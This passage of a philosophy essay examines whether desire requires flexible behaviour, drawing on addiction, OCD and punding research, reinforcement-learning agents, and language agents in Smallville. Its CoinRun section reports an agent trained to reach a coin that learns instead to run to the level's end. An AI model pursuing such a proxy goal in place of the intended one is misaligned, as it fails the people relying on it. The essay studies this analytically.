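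Pickard uses an argument by Chandra Sripada to explain why that matters. Controlling oneself means noticing an urge, attending to it, reasoning about it and revising one's plans, and each step can go wrong by chance. Suppose Ray has ten cravings a day and resists each one independently with a probability of 0.99. His chance of going a week without a drink is 0.99 to the power of 70, or about one half, and his chance of going thirty days is about 5%. These numbers are invented, and real cravings are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows that a person can be very likely to give in eventually without ever having an irresistible desire.

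### Why a person craves the drug

Addicted people crave drugs for different reasons. Pickard distinguishes three kinds of craving by what explains them, and allows that one person may have more than one kind.

*Cue-induced craving* is the kind that the theory of incentive salience explains. The person wants the drug for its own sake, and may not know why. The writer Tove Ditlevsen, who was recovering from opioid addiction, described looking at a lit pharmacy window and feeling, to her horror, a growing longing for pills.

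In *goal-focused craving*, a person wants the drug for what it does, such as relieving pain, boredom or withdrawal. Some patients who become dependent on opioids in hospital mistake withdrawal for flu. They don't crave opioids, because they have not yet learned that opioids would help. One study found that people who used both cocaine and heroin tended to associate cocaine with good moods and heroin with sadness or anger, which suggests they wanted different drugs for different purposes.

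*Attachment-based craving* comes from a relationship with the drug that has become an important part of the person's life. One homeless user compared heroin to running into a childhood friend. A person might find another way to relieve his pain and still grieve for heroin, as he might for someone he had loved.

These differences affect what counts as an alternative means. If Ray drinks only to calm his nerves, talking to a friend might calm him too, and we could test whether that is his only reason by seeing if he still wants whisky once he is calm. If he craves whisky for its own sake, talking is no substitute, but he can buy the whisky at the supermarket as well as at the corner shop. A man who turns down an effective treatment for his withdrawal may look rigid about means when he wants something other than relief, like the man who refused the hand gel because he wanted to wash in a particular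 order.

Holton and Berridge mention some smokers who would rather puff on a nicotine-free cigarette than receive nicotine through a vein. These smokers probably want to smoke, not just to get nicotine. If they wanted only nicotine, they would be passing over a sure way of getting it, and would be the best candidates so far for addicted people who are rigid about means. On the theory of incentive salience, a drug's pull spreads to the things that accompany it, so a smoker can come to want the cigarette itself. We can check this, for instance by seeing whether the smoker would walk to another room to get the nicotine-free cigarette.

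Holton and Berridge also describe cocaine users who scrabble for white specks that turn out to be sugar grains or pebbles. A user who takes the specks for cocaine is like Janet on her way to the closed shop. If he knows they are sugar and can't stop picking them up, he is more like the pigeon that lost its food by pecking at a light. We might doubt that he is still trying to get cocaine, even if he badly wants some.

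### Which readings are in danger

Addiction adds no new argument against the actual reading. An addicted man who buys from the same reliable dealer every Friday fails its test for the same reason as Nora with her tea.

The counterfactual reading would be false if someone craved a drug, had time to think, and still stuck to one useless routine despite knowing a better one. Ray is nothing like this, and neither were Singer's rats. The rats that keep seeking cocaine out of habit come closer, but craving doesn't explain their behaviour.

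We could recognise that an addicted person wanted the drug even if his behaviour showed no flexibility. He might report a craving, struggle to attend to anything else, and be distressed when the dealer didn't come. In such a case, unless we could find something masking his flexibility, we ought to give up the counterfactual reading. Hogarth's review makes it unlikely that such people are common, but it doesn't rule them out.

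Even that person would not be a counterexample to the capacity reading, since he would presumably still be flexible about getting his lunch. Addiction would count against the normality reading only if addicted people were generally rigid about how they get what they want, and the evidence suggests that they are often very resourceful.

Addiction is stronger evidence against two other ideas than against the idea that wanting involves flexible behaviour. One is that a desire fades when a person sees nothing good in its object, and the other is that someone who pursues a thing flexibly must be in control of whether to pursue it. If Ray had been unable to try another way of getting what he wanted, the closed shop might have kept him sober on Tuesday.

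## What do compulsions that follow one fixed routine aim at?

Leila washes her hands when she gets home from work. She counts to ten on each finger, and if she loses count she starts again from the first thumb. Some evenings this takes an hour, and the skin on her knuckles has split. She knows that her flatmate washes once and stays well. She would love to stop, but skipping a finger fills her with dread. Ray tried three ways of getting a drink, but Leila accepts only one way of getting clean, if getting clean is her aim.

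Leila has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Obsessions are recurring, intrusive thoughts, images or urges, and compulsions are physical or mental acts that a person feels driven to repeat. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard diagnostic manual defines a compulsion as an act done in response to an obsession or according to rules the person must follow rigidly. An observational study cited in that paper recorded between 7 and 38 episodes of hand-washing a day. Other people with OCD check, count or arrange things. The psychologist Claire Gillan and her colleagues interviewed a man they call Mr. J, who had lived with OCD for 31 years. He feared that if he left out his routines, he would lose his possessions or people who mattered to him in some unspecified disaster.

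Some people spend hours on a routine with no such fear behind it. The case report *Punding Behavior as a Red Flag for Dementia* cites Friedman's 1994 description of a 65-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who kept adding up tables of numbers for no obvious reason. Doctors call this *punding*. People collect objects, sort them, or take them apart and reassemble them, often losing sleep and neglecting family life. Punding occurs mainly in people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease and in long-term users of amphetamine or cocaine. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2026) reports rates from 1.4% of Parkinson's patients in an unselected group to 14% of those on higher doses of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. The true rates may be higher, because patients are reluctant to talk about it.

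Researchers disagree about how much medication dose matters in punding. In *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson's Disease with Punding*, the 10 patients with punding took more medication than the 43 without it, and had been ill for longer. But *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* (2014) cites research that found no link with dose. It also says that punding often grows out of a person's old job or hobby, and that people know it is pointless but continue even when they injure themselves.

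### Washing in order to be safe

One explanation of Leila's washing is that it serves a goal. An obsession about germs makes her anxious, and she washes to prevent illness, to end the anxiety, or to feel that she has done the job completely. Her routine is rigid because she trusts nothing else to work.

Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, object that many patients have too much insight for this to be true. A patient may know that flicking a light switch can't prevent a traffic accident, and still feel compelled to flick it. This is a good objection to the idea that she flicks it to prevent the accident, since she knows that wouldn't work, but a much weaker one to the idea that she wants relief. If flicking the switch has ended her dread every evening for years, she has good reason to believe that it will do so tonight.

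Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, used a computer model to find out which false beliefs would make someone wash over and over. Their simulated cooks were preparing dinner for guests and could cook, wash their hands, or check whether their hands were clean. The researchers varied the cooks' beliefs about how likely their hands were to get dirty, how bad it would be to make the guests ill, and how well washing and checking worked. They compared 5,000 cooks who washed or checked repeatedly with 5,000 who didn't. Only the belief about how well washing worked reliably distinguished the groups. The compulsive cooks underestimated the probability that a wash would clean dirty hands by 0.37 on average, and the others by 0.04.

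Repetition alone is poor evidence of habit, because someone who doubts that washing works may have reason to repeat it. Suppose Leila thinks there is an even chance that her hands are dirty, and will start cooking once she puts the chance below 5%. If she believes that each wash removes the dirt with probability *p*, then after *n* washes she puts the chance of dirt at 0.5 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, one wash brings it down to 2.5% and she can cook. If *p* is 0.3, it is still 5.9% after six washes and she needs a seventh. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out checking. The 2023 review *Obsessive-compulsive disorder* treats washing ten times after using the toilet as a sign of an automatic response, but someone who doubted that soap worked might do the same after careful thought.

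The model does less to explain why Leila accepts only one means. The simulated cooks had no hand gel or gloves, so washing was their only way to get clean, just as pressing the button was the prisoner's only way to get water. A real person who distrusted washing would have more reason than most people to try something else, unless she distrusted the alternatives even more. The doubt may also come from the ritual itself. Rigoux and colleagues note that healthy people begin to doubt too when experimenters make them check something excessively.

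### Fearing germs because one washes

Gillan and Robbins propose that the compulsion often comes before the obsession. On their account, Leila has developed a washing habit triggered by coming home. She feels a powerful urge that makes no sense to her, and concludes that she must be afraid of germs. In their letter *The chicken or the egg*, Kalanthroff, Abramovitch and colleagues say the prevailing view is the opposite, that obsessions drive the rituals.

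Gillan and Robbins base their proposal on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their beliefs to reduce conflict, including conflict between their beliefs and their actions. In a classic experiment, people did a very boring task, and the researchers then got some of them to tell newcomers that it was enjoyable. Those people later rated the task more favourably.

Once Leila is afraid, her washing keeps her afraid. She washes every evening and stays well, so she never finds out that she would have stayed well without washing. Like the visitor who knew only one road to her hotel, she doesn't know of an alternative that works, but in her case fear stops her from trying one.

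A person with a compulsion may feel that something is "not just right" until they have finished a ritual. The usual, goal-based explanation is that they repeat the act to get rid of this feeling. *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2017) sets out the habit account's explanation, that the urge to perform the act produces the feeling.

### Fruit, shocks and habit

*Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (Gillan and colleagues, 2011) reports the first direct test of the habit account. Participants saw boxes on a screen, each with a fruit on its door. Pressing the correct one of two keys opened the box to reveal a prize fruit that was worth points. The researchers later announced that two of the six prize fruits would now cost points, and showed each box for only a second. Participants had to press for the boxes that still earned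 points and leave the others alone. The researchers trained 21 patients and 30 healthy people, and gave this final test to 20 from each group. Patients pressed for 64% of the boxes that now cost points, and healthy people for 40%. The groups pressed about equally often for the boxes that still earned points. Patients with more severe symptoms were worse at holding back.

But the patients had also learned less about what was in the boxes. On a scale from 0 to 2, they scored 0.78 for knowing which prize each box held, compared with 1.43 for healthy people, although they knew almost as well which key to press. Even a flexible person can't avoid the cherries if she doesn't know which box contains them. Patients pressed for 76% of the bad boxes when the fruit on the door was unrelated to the prize inside, but for 41% when the two were the same. Healthy people improved as well, from 49% to 23%.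 Mr. J said that he had tried to do everything at first, found it too much, and then concentrated on getting the buttons right, which sounds like a sensible plan for someone who can't keep up. Gillan and colleagues say that their data don't show stronger habit formation in OCD, only weaker goal-directed control. They also could not exclude an effect of medication, which 19 of the 21 patients were taking.

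Their next experiment, reported in *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), was simpler. Twenty-five patients and 25 healthy people did the pedal task that de Wit and colleagues also used, in which pressing the left or right pedal prevents a shock to the wrist on that side. After three trials with each signal, both groups could hold back when a press was unnecessary. After another 30 trials with each signal, the researchers disconnected the electrode from the left wrist. The patients were more than four times as likely to go on pressing the left pedal, according to *Failure Modes of the Will*, an editorial on a later study by the same group. Yet the two groups rated the likelihood of a shock similarly, and skin measurements showed similar arousal.

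In the later study, *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), Gillan and colleagues repeated the task in a brain scanner with 37 patients and 33 healthy people. Patients again pressed more for the disconnected wrist than healthy people did. But only 15 of the 37 pressed for it at all, and the researchers classified anyone who pressed even once as having formed a habit. Patients who pressed more for the disconnected wrist tended to report a stronger urge to press (a correlation of 0.67).

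The brain scans don't clearly support the idea that patients form habits more easily. Those who kept pressing had more activity in the caudate, which researchers link to goal-directed action, but no difference in the putamen, which they link to habit. Gillan and colleagues concluded that the patients' goal-directed control was at fault. The editorial suggests that the caudate activity may reflect futile efforts to override the habit. It also offers a different explanation, that patients carry on as before because they fail to register that disconnecting the wire has created a new situation.

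The pressing may also be goal-directed. Pressing a pedal takes little effort and a shock hurts, so someone who thinks a shock very unlikely may still press to be on the safe side. Some patients in the 2014 study said they thought they could still get a shock, although moments earlier they had rated the chance as very low. Gillan and Robbins regard these remarks as early evidence that people invent fears to explain their habits. But these patients may have had a small doubt all along and taken it more seriously than other people would. Both groups gave similar ratings, which suggests that they had similar expectations, but they could still have differed in how much risk they would accept.

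Some people who are not patients also keep pressing. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* links this behaviour to stress in childhood, so it may not be specific to OCD. However, *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* (2024) reports that patients also fail to adjust when an act becomes less likely to cause its result, even though they say they have noticed the change. This is harder to explain by a lingering fear of shocks.

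### When repetition creates a want

Some recent work suggests that repetition can make an act attractive in itself. *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024) reports a study in which patients and healthy people practised sequences of movements on a phone app every day for a month. The sequences became equally automatic in both groups. Both groups adjusted when the choice between old and new sequences depended on money, but when it depended on physical effort, patients clearly preferred the sequences they had practised, especially if their compulsive symptoms were severe. The researchers suggest that these patients attach more value to familiar actions for their own sake.

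A person who will change sequences for money is doing more than responding to a cue. She seems to like or want the familiar sequence and to weigh that against other things. Gillan and Robbins come close to this idea when they quote George Eliot's remark, in *Silas Marner*, about repeating a movement "until the repetition has bred a want". If repetition does create a want, then the habit account explains where Leila's desire to wash came from but doesn't show that she has no such desire. Helen felt no urge to turn left towards her old office, whereas Leila's urge to wash is so strong that she can hardly think about anything else.

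In a study of urges in daily life by Teckentrup and colleagues, 179 people reported three times a day for six weeks on a compulsion of their choice, such as checking, washing, binge eating or looking at their phones. Thirty-nine had a diagnosis of OCD and tracked a compulsion typical of it. When people spent more time than usual on the compulsion, they also reported stronger urges to start it. This link was three times as strong as the link with obsessive thoughts and four times as strong as the link with anxiety. Only urges and attempts to resist predicted how much time people spent on the compulsion at the next report, five hours later, and both effects were small.

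The researchers interpret the importance of urges as consistent with habit. But we would also expect someone who wants to wash, whether for relief or for its own sake, to feel an urge to start. Obsessive thoughts might trigger a compulsion within minutes and leave no trace five hours later. Most participants had no diagnosis, and people with diagnosed OCD showed stronger links with anxiety and obsessive thoughts, as the goal-based account would predict.

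Both accounts may be true of the same person. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) points out that weak goal-directed control may allow a person to rely more on habit, so evidence for one account isn't evidence against the other. Teckentrup and colleagues suggest that obsessions may matter less over the years as the habit gets stronger.

### Interrupting, replacing and preventing the routine

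To find out what Leila's washing aims at, we could interrupt it, offer her a substitute, or prevent it for some time. The results we should expect depend on whether she wants an outcome for which she accepts only one means, wants the act itself, or wants neither.

| What happens | She wants safety or relief and trusts only this routine | She wants the routine itself | She wants neither |
|---|---|---|---|
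| Someone interrupts her | Finds a way to finish, unless the fear passes first | Finds a way to finish, even when calm | Doesn't go back to it once the cue has gone |
| Someone offers a substitute and convinces her that it works | Takes it | Turns it down | Ignores it, and starts washing at the next cue |
| A therapist helps her to hold back for weeks | Wants to wash less as she learns that she is safe or that the dread passes | Misses washing after the fear has gone | Washes less as the cue loses its hold, whatever she fears |

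These predictions assume that only one of the descriptions is true of her, and several may be.

People who are punding become irritated or anxious when interrupted, even though neither pleasure nor anxiety seems to drive the activity. But frustration is weak evidence of wanting. What they do next is better evidence. If someone hides the old man's tables of numbers and he writes out new ones, he wants to add up numbers. We have much less reason to think so if he complains and then sits quietly. Punding often involves collecting things to sort, which looks like the kind of preparation that distinguishes wanting an act from merely performing it. Research on addiction suggests that dopamine can increase wanting without increasing liking. If so, a person could want to sort buttons all night and find it unrewarding.

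How people feel after a compulsion is weak evidence of what they wanted from it. Teckentrup and colleagues cite a study that measured patients' urges second by second. The urges rose before a mental compulsion, such as silently repeating a phrase, and fell within about a minute afterwards. This fits a desire for relief, but a desire for the act itself would also fade once the person had done it.

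We could learn more from substitutes, provided the person trusts them. If Leila turns down hand gel because she thinks it doesn't kill germs, she might still want only to be clean. Some patients do use more than one method. Gillan and Robbins describe research on people who seemed to have obsessions without compulsions but turned out to perform mental rituals or seek reassurance compulsively. If Leila sometimes asks her flatmate whether her hands are clean, and washes for less time when the answer is yes, she has a second way of getting relief and is less rigid than she looks. The patients who practised with the phone app also used it more than healthy people did and reported some relief from their symptoms afterwards. Perhaps the new routine partly replaced the old ones, although taking part in a month of research might have helped for other reasons.

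Exposure and response prevention works for OCD much as it does for tics: patients face whatever triggers the compulsion and hold back from acting on it. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* describes a version for rats. Male rats learned over 8 or 20 days to avoid a shock that followed a tone. The researchers then played the tone while preventing the avoidance response. Afterwards, 75% of the rats trained for 20 days kept avoiding, compared with 37% of those trained for 8. With more days of prevention, the rats trained for longer were no longer more likely to keep avoiding.

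A habit theorist would say that the longer training produced a stronger habit. But it also gave the rats more evidence that their response kept them safe, and those rats were more anxious, which suggests that fear still played a part. Successful treatment in people is equally ambiguous, because not washing for weeks could teach Leila that she is safe or weaken the link between coming home and washing. We would learn more from the order of events. If her fear faded first and the urge followed, that would favour the goal-based account. If the urge went first, and she then said she couldn't remember what she had been afraid of, that would favour Gillan and Robbins.

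### When the person disowns the compulsion

Psychiatrists call a thought or act *ego-dystonic* if it clashes with how the person sees herself. Patients often describe their compulsions as unwanted habits, according to *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2017). If Leila says she doesn't want to wash, should we believe her?

There is a good case for believing her. She sees no point in the ritual, gets no pleasure from it, and has tried hard to stop. If desiring something involves seeing it in a favourable light, as Henden thinks, she doesn't desire to wash. We accepted Radioman's denial in the version where he crossed the street to avoid the electrical shop. If Leila has asked her flatmate to turn off the water after ten minutes and joined a waiting list for therapy, she too is finding ways to avoid what she says she doesn't want to do. Gillan and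 Robbins would add that we can explain her washing without supposing that she wants it.

However, she may put as much ingenuity into washing. She buys soap before it runs out, leaves parties early so that she can wash at home, and goes to a neighbour when the water is off. Unlike a stutter or a sneeze, her washing then depends on her beliefs about where and how she can do it. Pineda-Oliva's distinction between not wanting something and wanting not to want it fits her well. Her lack of pleasure in washing is little evidence that she doesn't want to wash, since a person can want a dentist to pull out a tooth without enjoying it.

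Leila's denial could mean that she doesn't want to wash for its own sake, that she wishes she had no desire to wash, or that she feels no pull towards washing at all. Her trips to the neighbour count against only the last reading. The desire is hers because it is a state of her mind that guides what she does, even if she doesn't stand behind it. The flexibility criterion concerns only whether she has the desire. But a therapist who told her "you want to wash" would probably mislead her, because in ordinary conversation that implies she is content to do it.

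It also matters which part of a compulsion a person disowns. Ray wished to be rid of his end, which was to drink. Mr. J might wish to be rid of counting and checking, but he would hardly disown his desire to keep the people he loves. If he counts for their sake, he rejects only the means and could give up the routine without giving up his end.

A person can judge an act pointless without denying that he wants to do it. A man who has taken the same radio apart every night for a month may agree with his wife that it is a waste of time. But if he then gets up at three in the morning to look for a smaller screwdriver, he still wants to take the radio apart.

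## Can a trained machine with a fixed policy want anything?

A rat keeps learning during the experiment that tests it, so it is hard to tell how fixed its habits are. Engineers can remove this uncertainty for a computer program by training it until it does its job well and then switching the learning off. From then on, it responds to the same situation in the same way, or chooses among responses with the same probabilities. This makes it about as regular as Ben, who pressed his button whenever a light came on.

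Many such programs come from *reinforcement learning*. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts to collect more reward over time. It ends up with a *policy*, a function that maps the state of its surroundings to an action or to probabilities over several actions. Engineers call such a program an agent, but that doesn't settle whether it wants anything.

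### Stored values and predicted results

Imagine a game that starts at a junction. Turning left earns 1 point and ends the round. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a room with a lever, and pulling the lever earns 10 points.

A *model-free* program has no representation of what leads to what. In one common method, Q-learning, it keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After every step it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

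R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the fraction is one half, and all the estimates start at 0. The first time the program turns right and pulls the lever, its estimate for the lever rises to 5, but its estimate for turning right stays at 0. The next time it turns right, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for turning right rises to 2.25, which is already more than the single point on the left. With practice, the estimate for the lever approaches 10 and the estimate for turning right approaches 9.

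A *model-based* program learns which state each action leads to and what reward to expect there, and uses this to predict the results of its actions. One such program, R-Max, looks a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the expected rewards for each sequence of actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

In an outcome devaluation test, each program is put straight into the room several times, with the lever now deducting 10 points, until it learns to leave the lever alone and score nothing. It is then returned to the junction. The model-based program turns left at once, because it can combine two facts that it learned separately, that turning right leads to the room and that the lever now deducts points. The model-free program still has an estimate of 9 for turning right, because that estimate changes only when it turns right. If the program is still learning,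 the estimate halves each time, and the program turns left on the fifth attempt. If its engineers have frozen it, it turns right every time.

This is why researchers often compare model-free learning with habit, though the comparison is imperfect. A model-free learner that lost its food by pecking at a light would learn to peck less, provided it sometimes happened not to peck. The pigeon on the omission schedule, however, started pecking again whenever the light signalled food.

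### Intent without looking ahead

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a program can act with intent even if it only looks up an action. Their interest is partly legal. Some offences, including fraud, require intent, so a court that refused to find intent in any program couldn't apply those laws to programs.

Ashton and Franklin use a definition from R. A. Duff's 1990 book on criminal liability, by which a person acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. If designers reward a program for X, the reward can stand in for wanting X. During training, the program becomes more likely to perform the act that brings about X more often, which can stand in for having the belief and acting on it.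 Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the notion of belief too far. They suggest that we may be able to call a model-free program intentional only if we consider it together with the environment it trained in.

They also cite Schlosser's argument that habitual acts can be intentional even though nobody deliberates about them. But Schlosser requires the agent to have consciously formed a relevant intention at some time. Omar presumably decided once to look after his teeth, but nothing in a program's trial and error obviously corresponds to that decision.

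Helen's drive to her old office raises a more basic problem. Her left turn has a history that fits Ashton and Franklin's account at least as well as the program's does, yet on the Monday after the move she didn't want to go where it led. The frozen program is in a similar position, since it keeps turning right at the junction whatever the lever now does.

They also suggest testing for disappointment. Similarly, Duff proposes that people intend those effects whose absence would make the act a failure in their own eyes. A program with stored values has something faintly like this. When the junction program reaches the room after the lever has lost its value, the error in its estimate is −9. But any shortfall of 9 points would produce the same error, so the error doesn't show which outcome the program was after. If the engineers keep only the policy when training ends, the program no longer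 has an estimate for the result to fall short of.

### What makes a machine an agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also looks to a program's training, but he asks only what distinguishes agents from other things that respond to their surroundings. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts if it has learned to respond selectively to some feature of the world through an inner state that tracks that feature. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, would then be an agent. It learned to label pictures of pandas correctly, but it isn't pursuing anything.

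AlexNet's answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so it never needs to take the consequences of its answers into account. A game-playing program has to learn that a move which brings no reward now may lead to a position where it can get a large one. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*, the value something has as a means. On his view, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs through a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Model-based programs meet this condition by looking ahead, and model-free programs meet it because their learning passes credit back from a reward to the acts that led to it.

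| System | Where its responses come from | Is it an agent, for Butlin? |
|---|---|---|
| An image classifier such as AlexNet | Training supplied the right answer for each picture | No |
| A robot that follows a programmed route through one maze | The programmer worked out the route | No |
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | It learned from rewards, but its choices never change its situation | Generally not |
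| A game-playing program, frozen after reinforcement learning | It learned which acts lead to later rewards | Yes |
| A copy that learned to imitate the game-playing program | Training supplied the right act for each state | No |
| A language model that has learned only to predict the next word | Training supplied the next word, and the model's guesses didn't affect later inputs | No |

Butlin prefers to say that an output is an action if the right kind of process explains it. On this view, a program becomes an agent gradually as it learns, and remains one after its engineers stop the learning. One could say instead that an agent must still be able to learn, so stopping the learning would end the program's agency.

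A perfect imitator does whatever the original would do in every state, so it is exactly as flexible. Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because only the original learned from the consequences of its acts. The action-based theory defines desire in terms of dispositions to act, so it seems to have to treat the two alike. Millikan's and Papineau's theories, which define desire by its function, could treat them differently, as Butlin does.

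Being an agent in Butlin's sense falls far short of wanting a particular thing. He says his notion of a goal isn't meant to capture the difference between goal-directed action and habit. The frozen junction program is an agent on his account, but it fails the devaluation test. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin describes a more demanding form of agency. He argues that programs that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of something we may reasonably call "action for reasons". The junction game makes this plausible, because only the program that looked ahead could use what it had learned about the lever before it reached the room again.

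### The runner that passes the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a model-free agent on the video game CoinRun, in which a figure runs and jumps through a level, avoiding hazards, to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

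The agent's only reward in training had come from reaching the coin. Ashton and Franklin suggest that rewarding a program for something might plausibly be enough to make the program want it. If so, this agent would want the coin even while running straight past it. It is more natural to say that, if the agent wants anything, it wants to reach the end of the level. During training, reaching the end always meant reaching the coin, so a researcher watching the agent succeed could not have told which one it was pursuing.

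Whether the agent is rigid or flexible depends on the goal we assume it has, as it did for the man who washed his hands in a fixed order. If the goal is the coin, the agent is rigid, because it takes its usual route when a different one is needed, but if the goal is the end of the level, it is flexible, because it adjusts its jumps to whatever is in the way.

The agent may just be moving right, which usually takes it to the end of the level, without aiming for the end. An experimenter could test this with levels that end on the left, or with a detour that leads left before it turns back. If the agent kept pushing right against a wall, its skill with obstacles wouldn't show that it wanted to reach the end, just as Helen's skill at keeping to her lane didn't show that she wanted to reach the old office.

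On Butlin's account, the agent has a goal whichever of these is true, because it learned to act in ways that led to more reward. By that standard, it fails when it misses the coin. But the standard comes from its past training, and failing to meet it doesn't show that anything in the agent now is directed at the coin.

### Trying to measure goal-directedness

More recent work tries to measure how goal-directed systems are, including the language models behind chatbots. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard 2025) critically reviews several proposals. MacDermott and colleagues call a system goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises for that outcome. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for wanting the cheese, and one that always takes the single best turn scores highest.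 In the original CoinRun levels, assuming that the agent optimises for the coin would predict its behaviour about as well as assuming that it optimises for the end of the level. With the coin elsewhere, the two scores should differ.

A measure like this has trouble with agents that lack options. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. No path is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system can't be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. That would be a poor account of wanting, because the prisoner would score zero for water if the wire behind her button were cut, however thirsty she was. It may still be a reasonable account of what behaviour can show, since an observer could no longer learn much from her presses.

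Everitt and colleagues try to separate willingness from ability. They estimate a system's abilities in controlled conditions, work out the best it could do at a task with those abilities, and judge its willingness to use them against that standard. This would keep us from mistaking a weak system for an indifferent one, much as we shouldn't conclude that a man has no desire to lift a weight just because he isn't strong enough to lift it.

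Xu and Rivera instead train classifiers on the internal activity of models that learned from either sparse or frequent feedback, assuming that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. Such a classifier depends heavily on this assumption, because it can detect only what its training examples have in common.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system. One of their arguments is that we can always describe a goal more finely. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and it is hard to say in general how a test should distinguish the two. This difficulty applies to people and rats too, but a test can still help us choose between two candidate goals, even if no test could settle the choice among all of them. Moving the coin gave Langosco and colleagues evidence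 against one stated goal, just as making a rat ill gave psychologists evidence about whether it was pressing for pellets.

### Agents with goals in writing

A *language agent* is a language model inside software that lets it act over time. The software stores observations, goals and plans as text and passes the relevant parts to the model, which proposes what to do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

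Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this example against several theories of desire. On Stalnaker's definition, the character seems to have a desire, because it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce a successful party if its stored observations were true. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has desires if attributing them to it is a good way to predict what it does, and it would be hard to explain the character's many conversations without mentioning the party. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor take a desire to be an inner representation with the right causal powers. The character's goal is stored in its memory as an English sentence, and that sentence helps to cause what it does.

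On pleasure-based theories, wanting requires a disposition to feel pleasure, so language agents have no desires if they can't feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of desire don't require consciousness. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because the popularity of the other theories doesn't show that they are right.

Butlin responded in the paper *The agency in language agents*. Its abstract on PhilPeople begins with the worry that language agents may not be agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to Sorbonne Université's lecture slides on the exchange, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he accepts that the Smallville characters are agents, since their memory and reflection let them learn which outputs serve their goals. But he denies that this is enough for desire, using the example of Radioman,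 whose state has no connection with his other concerns. A language agent might represent a goal and act on it in the same isolated way.

According to the slides, Butlin proposes that desire has two further requirements:

- *Practical reasoning*: the process that selects actions must have the job of finding actions that serve the agent's objectives.
- *Coherence*: the agent must acquire and change its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together, such as becoming frustrated by conflicting desires and revising them.

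It is uncertain whether the Smallville characters meet the practical reasoning requirement. A language model learns to predict text, so it may write what a party planner would do next because people write about party planners that way. An actor who reaches for a glass because it is in the script need not be thirsty. But predicting what planners do may also have taught the model to plan, and finding out would require studying what it has learned. The characters fail the coherence requirement because their designers fixed their goals, and reflection changes their memories but not those goals.

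The coherence requirement is harder to defend as a condition on every desire. Pineda-Oliva describes a man who likes noisy surroundings because a demon gave him that disposition, and we would still readily say that he wants noise. Butlin could answer that this desire joins many others that the man acquired in the normal way, whereas a Smallville character has no such background. But then the requirement applies to the agent as a whole, and any particular desire can have a strange origin. Pineda-Oliva would also reject the starting point, since he thinks Radioman does want to turn on radios.

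Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss compulsion, but to decide which desires matter to how well a life goes. They borrow Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. On one proposal they consider, an agent is genuinely attracted to an act only if it arrives at the act by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. They say this proposal would exclude rote habits and, plausibly, drug addiction.

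Ray is a problem for this proposal. He reasoned his way from the corner shop to the supermarket and then to his neighbour, much as the character in Smallville reasoned about its party. If what matters is reasoning about means, his craving counts as genuine attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude addiction because a chemical has hijacked the normal process that produces desires. But they would then have to say what the normal process is for a language agent, whose designers wrote its goal in a file.

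### Fixed weights and varied means

The Smallville characters could plan their party without any change to the language model that ran them, because new events went into their memories instead. Language agents in 2026 often work similarly on much longer tasks, such as repairing a large program. The model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its responses, typically stay fixed throughout the task, while the text it receives keeps changing.

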